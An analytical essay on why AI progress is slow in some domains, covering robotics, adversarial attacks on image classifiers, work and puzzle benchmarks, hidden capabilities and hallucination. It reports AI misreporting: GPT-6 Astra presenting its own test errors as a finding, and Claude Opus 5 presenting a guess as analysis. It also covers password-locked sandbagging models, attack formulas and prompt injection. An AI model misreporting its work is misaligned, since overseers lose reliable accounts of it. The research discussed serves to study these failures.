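Robots have welded car bodies since the 1960s by repeating a programmed movement, but general manipulation means handling varied objects in unfamiliar places. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on average scrambles and 20% on the hardest. OpenAI later closed its robotics team because, according to co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the company could progress faster in areas with plenty of data.

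Investors have since returned to robotics. The robot maker Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, and Physical Intelligence, which develops models for controlling robots, raised $600 million two months later. Most of the money for general-purpose robots is therefore recent, so robotics is a weaker example than self-driving of a field that stayed slow despite heavy investment.

Robots had modest results outside the laboratory in 2025. Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours, but this was a single repeated task. Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't trained in, with some failures. 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have human operators control it remotely for chores it couldn't do.

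The usual explanation for slow progress in robotics is a lack of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had recorded the movements and forces involved in folding a shirt. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg pointed out in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model. That November, the startup Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of physical work, which was an unusually large collection. Hours of reading and hours of movement aren't equivalent, but the difference in scale is large. Simulation helps less than it does for software, because cloth, friction and soft objects are hard to simulate accurately.

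Progress then sped up in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one rating, on which a lead of d points over a rival means odds of

10^(d/400) to 1

of scoring higher on the same test. Physical Intelligence's π0, the best system in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has 2,051, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1. The leading system's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks after the start of September.

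Those odds only rank the systems. For a more concrete measure, Playground tracked the share of tasks in five tests that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in three months. On the hardest tasks for real robots, however, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Playground projects that the best model will finish nine in ten of these tasks in a year if the recent pace holds, or about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. The faster projection rests on less than three months of data, and two releases eight days apart account for most of the rise. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

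The two leading systems are general language models that control a robot by writing code. Playground suspects that laboratories have begun to train them specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, coding ability mostly predicts robot skill, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than its coding scores predict and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 190 points higher. Adjusting for general ability as well hardly changed these gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points in robot control. This pattern fits targeted effort at two companies, though Playground acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause.

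### Image classifiers under attack

An image classifier is a program that names the main object in a picture. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues showed that they could make one misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In a simple version of this attack, software calculates how each number in the picture affects the classifier's error and moves it a small step in the harmful direction:

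x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here x is the picture, ∇L describes how the error L changes with each number in x, and ε is the step size.

The attack works because many tiny changes add up. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attack shifts each number by an ε of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, the total can shift by 0.96, which can easily be enough to change the answer.

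Researchers have written thousands of papers on attacks that alter pictures to fool image classifiers, and on how to stop them. The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers create altered pictures throughout training and train the classifier to label them correctly. This multiplies the computation needed for training, because finding a change that fools the classifier takes several extra rounds of calculation for every picture.

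Many other defences turned out not to work. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the attacker's calculation difficult, and the researchers got around six completely and one partly. Much of the field's effort had gone into blocking existing attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

RobustBench, a public ranking, now tests defences with a standard set of strong attacks. It mainly measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, an ordinary classifier scores close to zero when ε is 8/255. A standard method from 2017 scores about 44%, and the best entry in 2024 scored about 75%, an average gain of roughly 4.5 points a year.

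Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found in 2024 that human accuracy on this test levels off near 90%, because some of the changes alter what a person sees. Researchers closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap to 90% in seven years. But the test uses tiny pictures, and the defender knows in advance how large the changes can be. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, the leading scores were only about 60% against changes half the size.

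### Professional work to an employer's standard

AI labs have put a lot of targeted effort into office work through expert contracts and practice tasks, which are now a large industry. However, most tests of office work are simpler than a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession.

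*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders use the same list of requirements that they would apply to a colleague's work, so a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand over the task. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

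Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

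Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their own work may not help much.

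The best average may have risen from 65% to about 82% within a month. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model closed nearly half of the remaining gap. General progress doesn't explain its lead well, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's overall capability index. Anthropic may have trained more for this kind of work. The sample is small, though, and represents one employer.

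Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The study's results understate the models' overall usefulness because it leaves out tasks once the models can do them.

Scores are also low on other tests with a similar standard. In the Remote Labor Index, models attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, and a project counts only if human judges rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though the newer models also had a better harness. In AA-Briefcase, models work through projects scattered across thousands of emails, transcripts and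 other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 ranked first but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

### Learning a board game by practice

Employees usually get better at a job by doing it. To test whether models do too, Epoch AI has them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model gets the rules and a place to keep notes. In the standard version of the test, EBR-bench, it plays ten times, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games.

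The first results, in July 2026, were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the models' scores stayed roughly flat however often they played. The models also took too much "fatigue", which uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and a random player 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models tried few decks, though the choice of deck can double the achievable score. A guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

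Epoch AI later added a direct measure of learning:

learning score = score after ten games − score in a two-game run

For the second figure, the model has to do its best from the start, with no practice games. A model that completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 3. In July, at the time of an outside audit, these scores were zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained between two and three.

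GPT-6 Astra's scores had also jumped. According to an October update listed on Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*, the model got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, as the best human player had. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip most of the skills the game was supposed to test. Ou's more recent *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

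Progress on EBR-bench was therefore slow for only a few months, and it is doubtful whether the benchmark belongs among domains with heavy investment. Epoch AI thought in July that AI companies probably hadn't made such games a priority. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they have spent since then on learning from experience in general. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a test of this ability in June, said that the ability had attracted substantial interest but had no high-quality benchmark. The auditors also thought that EBR-bench's setup held models back, for example by not warning them before it condensed their earlier work into a summary, so the early results may have partly reflected poor elicitation.

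### Difficulty, misdirected effort and stricter standards

A stricter standard of success explains much of the apparent slowness. A self-driving car that fails once in 1,000 miles completes about 99% of ten-mile trips without a failure, which would be an excellent score on most AI tests. At one failure in a million miles, it completes 99.999%. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated a test of telecom support by scoring 99.3%, which is about one failure in 140 tasks. If a phone company would accept only one failure in 100,000, the model would have to halve its failure rate more than nine times, and progress in tool calling might look slow too.

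The same applies to professional work. Fable 5.2 meets about 82% of Epoch AI's requirements, which would look like rapid progress on a test that gave partial credit. However, it doesn't complete any task to the employee standard. Strict scoring is reasonable in both domains, since passengers need the whole journey to be safe and employers have to pay someone to find and fix the mistakes.

Waymo improved slowly, by less than one doubling a year, even before it reached the rarest failures, so a demanding standard can't fully explain the pace. Physical testing is a likely cause. A developer can run thousands of copies of a software task overnight, but a car has to drive each mile, and simulations include only situations that somebody has thought of or recorded.

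Robot manipulation best supports the idea that developers made the wrong kind of effort. Companies spent years on specialised robot models, and general language models then overtook them within months. But that judgement relies partly on hindsight. Language models that could write good control code didn't exist in 2019, so OpenAI couldn't have used them for its robotic hand. Progress may have been slow simply because the field needed a tool that hadn't yet been developed elsewhere.

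In professional work, developers may be concentrating on the parts that are easiest to score, much as they targeted mathematics and code first. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a METR trial in which models designed new tests of AI ability. The researchers who graded the tests found none of them useful. An automatic grader can check whether a spreadsheet adds up, but rewarding a model for noticing which finding matters would require a grader much closer to an experienced editor.

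Slow progress in making image classifiers robust to attack is the best evidence that some domains are intrinsically difficult. Researchers have written thousands of papers on the problem, with free data, an automatic score and a problem small enough for a university to work on, all of which helped in other domains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that more computation would raise robust accuracy only gradually, and that getting close to the human level this way would be impractical. The evidence is still incomplete, because nobody has trained a robust classifier with as much computation as a leading language model. Companies have had little commercial reason to spend heavily on the problem, since an attacker can often do more damage by simpler means, such as planting instructions in text that a language model reads.

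## What a low score in an unattended domain shows

Researchers have worked for more than a decade on protecting image classifiers from tampering, so the low scores there are good evidence that the problem is hard. A low score is much weaker evidence in a domain where developers have hardly tried, because models would probably do badly there whether the problem was hard or easy. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how much weaker.

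### Bayes' rule and a low score

Call a barrier lasting if years of heavy targeted effort would not remove it. Suppose someone thinks, before seeing any test, that there is a 30% chance of a lasting barrier in some domain and a 70% chance that developers have merely neglected it. Models then score low. The revised probability of a lasting barrier is

P(lasting | low) = P(low | lasting) × P(lasting) / P(low)

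where P(low) is the overall chance of a low score, counting both possibilities. Say a low score is 95% likely if the barrier is lasting and 80% likely if the domain is only neglected. (It isn't certain in a neglected domain because spillover sometimes produces a good score anyway.) The result is

0.95 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.34

so the low score has moved the probability from 30% to 34%.

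Now suppose developers had worked hard on the domain for two years before the test. A low score is then 90% likely if the barrier is lasting, but only 15% likely if it isn't, since two years of work would usually have raised the score. The same calculation puts the probability of a lasting barrier, given a low score, at 0.27 / 0.375, or 72%.

All five inputs are guesses. The result depends mainly on the starting probability and on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is about 1.2 under neglect and 6 after heavy effort. A ratio near 1 changes a belief little, so at 1.2 someone who starts at 60% moves only to 64%.

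The most debatable input is the 15% chance that a removable barrier survives two years of effort. Google failed with 20% of its 30 candidate languages in 2022, but those were promising candidates. In a domain that improves as slowly as self-driving, the chance might be 50%, which would lower the final figure from 72% to 44%.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that at least two of them finished each game the foundation kept. In March 2026 the four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50%.

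The scoring rule is strict. For each completed level, a model earns

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the model used. Using twice as many actions earns 25%, and using ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. Critics objected that this makes models look worse than they are, but the rule can't explain the March scores. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the typical human number of actions, so any completed level was worth roughly 4% or more. Models that scored below 1% had completed very few levels.

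The table covers the next eight months. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses earlier turns when they get too long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
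| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores are ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

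The models had some of the ability before their scores rose. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% in a harness that researchers had built by hand. Zeng and colleagues later built a harness that makes a model write the rules of the game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the 25 public games under ARC Prize's conditions, but it scored 95.35% with this harness and a second attempt, with more effort, at any game that went badly.

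The public games are easier than the private ones, though, and harness builders can study them in advance. The hand-built harness worked very well for Opus 4.6 on one game, but the model scored 0.0% with it on another. The foundation concludes that models could perceive the games and respond in the required format, but needed someone else to supply the strategy.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was coming up with much of the strategy itself. ARC Prize found that the model's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. Memory still made a large difference. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the adapted one. Nobody seems to have published scores for the March models in the adapted harness, so their failure may have been partly a memory problem.

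It isn't clear how much of this gain came from targeted effort. OpenAI may have trained on similar games, or the gain may have been a side effect of work on agents in general. The foundation already suspected that training had covered its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used their number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it. François Chollet, who created the series, had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, depending on how heavily developers targeted it. Small teams did target it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate contest on the test with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

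The cause of the higher scores hardly matters for the Bayesian question. The barrier wasn't lasting either way, and an observer who moved from 30% to 34% in March would have been right to move no further. The foundation was too confident that models would keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

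The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that the model is a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His doubt about what a *high* score shows is reasonable, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs lack.

### Chess and the training mix

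In a 2026 talk, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gave an often-repeated example of neglect. According to the wiki page *Jagged Intelligence*, he said that GPT-4 was better at chess than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data, although the improvement looked like the result of a bigger model. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes his conclusion that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

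An appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms part of this. It states that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games recorded as lists of moves, and only games by players with an Elo rating of 1,800 or higher, so someone evidently selected them with care. But the appendix doesn't compare this with GPT-3.5's data, so it can't show that chess data made the difference between the two models.

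Other evidence suggests that GPT-4 wasn't special in this respect. The blog post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* describes an experiment with davinci-002, a much weaker OpenAI model. Given no prompt, the model writes the kinds of text that its training made most likely, and 4% of what it wrote was chess games. Chess games are short, so their share of the training text was probably below 4%, and OpenAI may have added them in a later stage of training.

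The jump is also less clear than it seems in the story. In September 2023, users found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of chatting, played chess at about 1,800 Elo. About 99.7% of its moves were legal, and it played better than GPT-4. Karpathy's account may still be right about the chat version of GPT-3.5, which played badly, but chat training had probably damaged or hidden the underlying model's skill.

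Willison describes later experiments by the blogger Dynomight that support the same conclusion. GPT-4o played poorly when the prompt only asked for a move. It played almost as well as the old instruct model when the prompt included three worked examples and had it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next. Anyone who had tested only the plain prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

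Other evidence still supports the general point about data. At the time, Willison noted that no other company's models had shown any skill at chess, and he thought OpenAI's chess data was the reason. One programmer also trained a tiny model, with 50 million parameters, only on 5 million chess games, and it reached about 1,300 Elo after a day on four gaming graphics cards. A large general model that plays worse than that is very unlikely to face a lasting barrier.

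### Analogue clocks

Reading an analog clock is a good candidate for a neglected skill, since almost nobody pays for it. Photographs of clocks are also poor training data, because advertisers often set watches to about ten past ten. On *ClockBench*, a test Alek Safar published in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. The 2026 *AI Index*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports 50.1% for the best model and about 90% for people. Models therefore closed about half of the gap in about seven months.

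In 2022 Charig Yang, Weidi Xie and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford trained a specialised network on artificially generated clock faces, and it could read most of the clocks in real photographs. That result alone makes a lasting barrier unlikely, even if general models score poorly at reading clocks.

Light training of a general model has worked less well. Tairan Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on pictures of clocks, and it became much better at reading clocks of the same kind. It still had trouble when they distorted the dial or changed the shape of the hands. The model seems to have learned what ordinary clocks look like more than how to read them. A developer who wanted a reliable clock reader would presumably need much more varied pictures, which a program can easily draw.

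### Experiments with hidden skills

In all these cases, outsiders have to guess whether a model lacked a skill or had it but didn't show it. Experimenters can avoid guessing by hiding a skill on purpose and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a model that could solve mathematics problems or write programs appeared unable to. The researchers then trained the locked models further without the password, and a few high-quality worked examples were often enough to restore the skill completely. Training on one kind of task also tended to unlock others, even those with a different password. When the researchers could score answers but had no worked examples, reinforcement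 learning often worked too, though less reliably.

These models were small by today's standards, and a little fine-tuning had created the lock, so it's not very surprising that a little more removed it. The result mainly shows that tests using prompts alone can mislead, because a model can fail every question and still do well after fine-tuning on a few examples.

Methods meant to erase a model's knowledge, known as "unlearning", also often leave it recoverable. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have erased, then tested them on the others. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. This can't have come from the retraining text, which didn't contain the tested facts.

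Leaving the material out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Training the models afterwards on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to teach them the subject. Raising a low score can therefore take anything from a handful of examples to hundreds of millions of tokens. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a search tool might make up for what a model hasn't learned.

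### Dangerous skills that developers choose not to train

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide how to release the models. On these tests, unlike most, developers have reasons to want low scores, and they sometimes work towards them.

Anthropic says it tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. It had already built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with stronger cyber abilities that it offered only to selected organisations. For Claude Opus 5, it avoided some of the training relevant to these abilities.

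A low score for a model like this is not evidence for or against a lasting barrier. The developer has arranged for the score to be low, so a low score might be 95% likely whether or not the barrier is lasting. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and the probability of a lasting barrier stays at 30%. In the case of Opus 4.7, the barrier was already known not to be lasting, because Mythos Preview had the abilities that Opus 4.7 was supposed to lack.

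The score is still useful for deciding whether to release that model. If testers with good tools and plenty of attempts can't get it to break into a system, an ordinary customer with similar access probably can't either. This assurance weakens as attackers gain more options. A customer can write a better harness, as outsiders did for ARC-AGI-3, and someone who steals the model's weights, or downloads them if they're published, can also train it.

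How much that training would achieve depends on what the developer did. If Anthropic's work on Opus 4.7 mostly suppressed an existing skill, the password experiments suggest that a thief could restore it with little training. If Opus 5 never practised the skill, there may be less to restore. But breaking into software draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, which Anthropic trains its models heavily to do. Coding training could therefore keep raising cyber ability in models that nobody trained for it.

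A low score is more informative if the developer has tried to raise it. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It gave them practice tasks, and web browsing for the biology work. They still scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be under its threshold for high risk. This is much better evidence than an ordinary test, because it is closer to the 15% case in the example than to the 80% case. But the result covers only the training OpenAI tried in 2025, and an attacker could use better methods later.

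The password experiments also suggest a problem for future tests. Hidden skills were easiest to restore with good worked examples, but if a skill exceeds that of every human expert, there may be nobody who can write such examples.

### When "nobody tried" becomes an excuse

The argument from neglect is easy to abuse. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can say that nobody has really tried to fix the problem, or that those who tried should have tried harder. Even for image classifiers, they can point to the additional computation that nobody has used. If that answer is always enough, no result could count against the claim that neglect explains the failure.

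Some predicted limits have also held. Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 and argued that models that only reproduce patterns from their training data would fail it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest language models still failed it in March 2026 when they answered without reasoning first, even though developers had spent years making such models larger. Outsiders also worked on the test in a 2020 public contest that drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles.

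That limit applied to one method, and it mattered much less once OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. People who said in 2020 that bigger models alone wouldn't solve the puzzles were right, but it was wrong to conclude that AI wouldn't solve them soon. Many disputes about barriers confuse these two claims. When heavy effort with one method fails, the failure is good evidence against that method but weaker evidence against others.

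*ARC-AGI-3* also gives a more specific account of where neglect is a good explanation for a low score. It argues that developers can automate a domain if the underlying model has broad enough knowledge of it and they can check answers exactly. Chess, clocks and puzzle games meet both conditions, at least once a developer supplies the data, but deciding which research finding matters does not. On this view, someone judging a domain without exact checks should start well above 30% and be more pessimistic about a low score there, even if no one has worked on the domain. The account fits most of the evidence so far, though its claim that models can't adapt efficiently to new domains looks weaker since GPT-6 Astra.

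### Making the claim testable

In a fair test, the organisers would list neglected domains before anyone works on them. For each domain, they would fix the human baseline, the harness, the budget and the date of the final test. They would also define a low score in advance, for example as less than half the human baseline, and publish the failures along with the successes.

The worked example makes a prediction that such a test could check. It assumes that 30% of barriers are lasting and that 10% of those domains would nevertheless stop scoring low after two years of heavy effort. Of the remaining 70%, 85% would. The overall success rate is

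0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.625

or about 12 or 13 domains out of 20. If seven or fewer succeeded, the inputs would be hard to defend, because the chance of a result that poor would be only about 1% if the domains were independent. The organisers would also need a comparison group of similar domains that nobody worked on, to separate the effect of the effort from spillover.

A laboratory is unlikely to spend heavily on 20 domains to settle this question, but researchers can run smaller versions of the experiment. Chess is convenient because they can control everything a model learns about it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corpus of 54 billion tokens of chess games for pre-training and 156,000 puzzles for post-training, sorted into five levels of difficulty. With materials like these, researchers can leave out one kind of position, measure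 the resulting low score, and count how many examples are needed to raise it. They also have to hold back some puzzles to check that the model has learned more than the examples, as *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) does with 1,000 from each of 74 themes.

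## Factual errors and planted instructions

Far more customers pay for reliability than for a model's ability to read clocks. A law firm can't depend on a model that invents court cases, and a company can't let an agent handle its email if a stranger can take control of the agent by sending it a message. Developers therefore have commercial as well as safety reasons to reduce factual errors and make models resist planted instructions. Since late 2025, resistance to planted instructions has improved quickly, while progress on factual errors has been uneven.

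### Why models guess

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces these errors to both main stages of training.

Pre-training teaches a model patterns, but some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

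rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

where the second rate is how often the model would misjudge whether a statement is true, on a list that is half true and half false. If it would misjudge 10% of them, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. Asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

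This limit applies to models fresh from pre-training. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but ordinary scoring discourages that. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If each wrong answer costs c points, the guess earns

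0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × c

which stays above zero until c reaches 3/7, or about 0.43. Guessing therefore pays unless an error costs more than 3/7 of what a correct answer earns. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want those tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, because they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much. A developer can use one small test to stop a model from opening every reply with "Certainly", since the change doesn't hurt the model's performance elsewhere. But a model that stops guessing loses points on most of the tests customers compare.

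The same incentive can arise in reinforcement learning. Anthropic used software to summarise over a million transcripts from the training of Claude Opus 5 and found unexpectedly many in which the model sounded confident about an answer it was unsure of. In one transcript, about a cube-folding puzzle, the model chose B in its reasoning as the typical answer to such problems, then presented B in its reply as the result of an analysis.

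### Wrong answers and missing answers

In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. GPT-4o got 38% right, got 61% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. When OpenAI announced the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two newer small models on the same test. o4-mini, from April 2025, got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, from August 2025, got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

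Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in four months, although the newer model answered no more questions correctly. OpenAI has said that reducing factual errors was one of its focuses in training GPT-5, so the drop looks like the result of targeted effort. o4-mini would still rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but GPT-5-thinking-mini comes out ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a correct one (2/49).

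Declining to answer seems to be a separate skill from knowing the answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject of a question correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

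*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Its main group of models wrongly treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33.4% when asked what it meant. The models evidently had some information about what was real but didn't use it when a question assumed the concept existed. Models that were good at declining these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so part of their success came from general caution.

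Later OpenAI models didn't improve steadily. According to OpenAI figures reported by the news site Aigazine, the share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3% for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2, all in their reasoning modes. GPT-5.2's rate is about a third lower than GPT-5.1's, but only about a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

OpenAI's most recent results are better but harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged for errors, the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The comparison may favour newer models because OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had failed.

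Anthropic's models have become more accurate without a matching fall in errors. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, covers 41 topics without web access. It subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives zero for declining, so it already applies the one-point penalty. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Opus 4.8 on this test but also hallucinated 6% more. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 attempted about 17 more questions per hundred, with 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. That is an improvement for a user who wants an answer whenever the model is at least 50% sure, but not for one who wants an answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

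Claude Fable 5 shows the same split. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Fable 5 may be better than the second ranking suggests, because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and is the share of those it answers wrongly instead of declining. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30. If its successor gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10, the number of wrong answers hasn't changed, but the hallucination rate has risen from 40% to 67%. Some Claude models did improve, and Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5's hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6's.

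Programming allows a comparison over a longer period. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous if someone has published harmful code under that name. In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement on five newer models and found rates from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, was 4.80%, so the weaker developers seem to have caught up while the best result barely changed in two years. The comparison leaves out the most powerful models of 2026, which may do better.

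### Planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material it reads as text in the same input, and has to learn which parts to obey.

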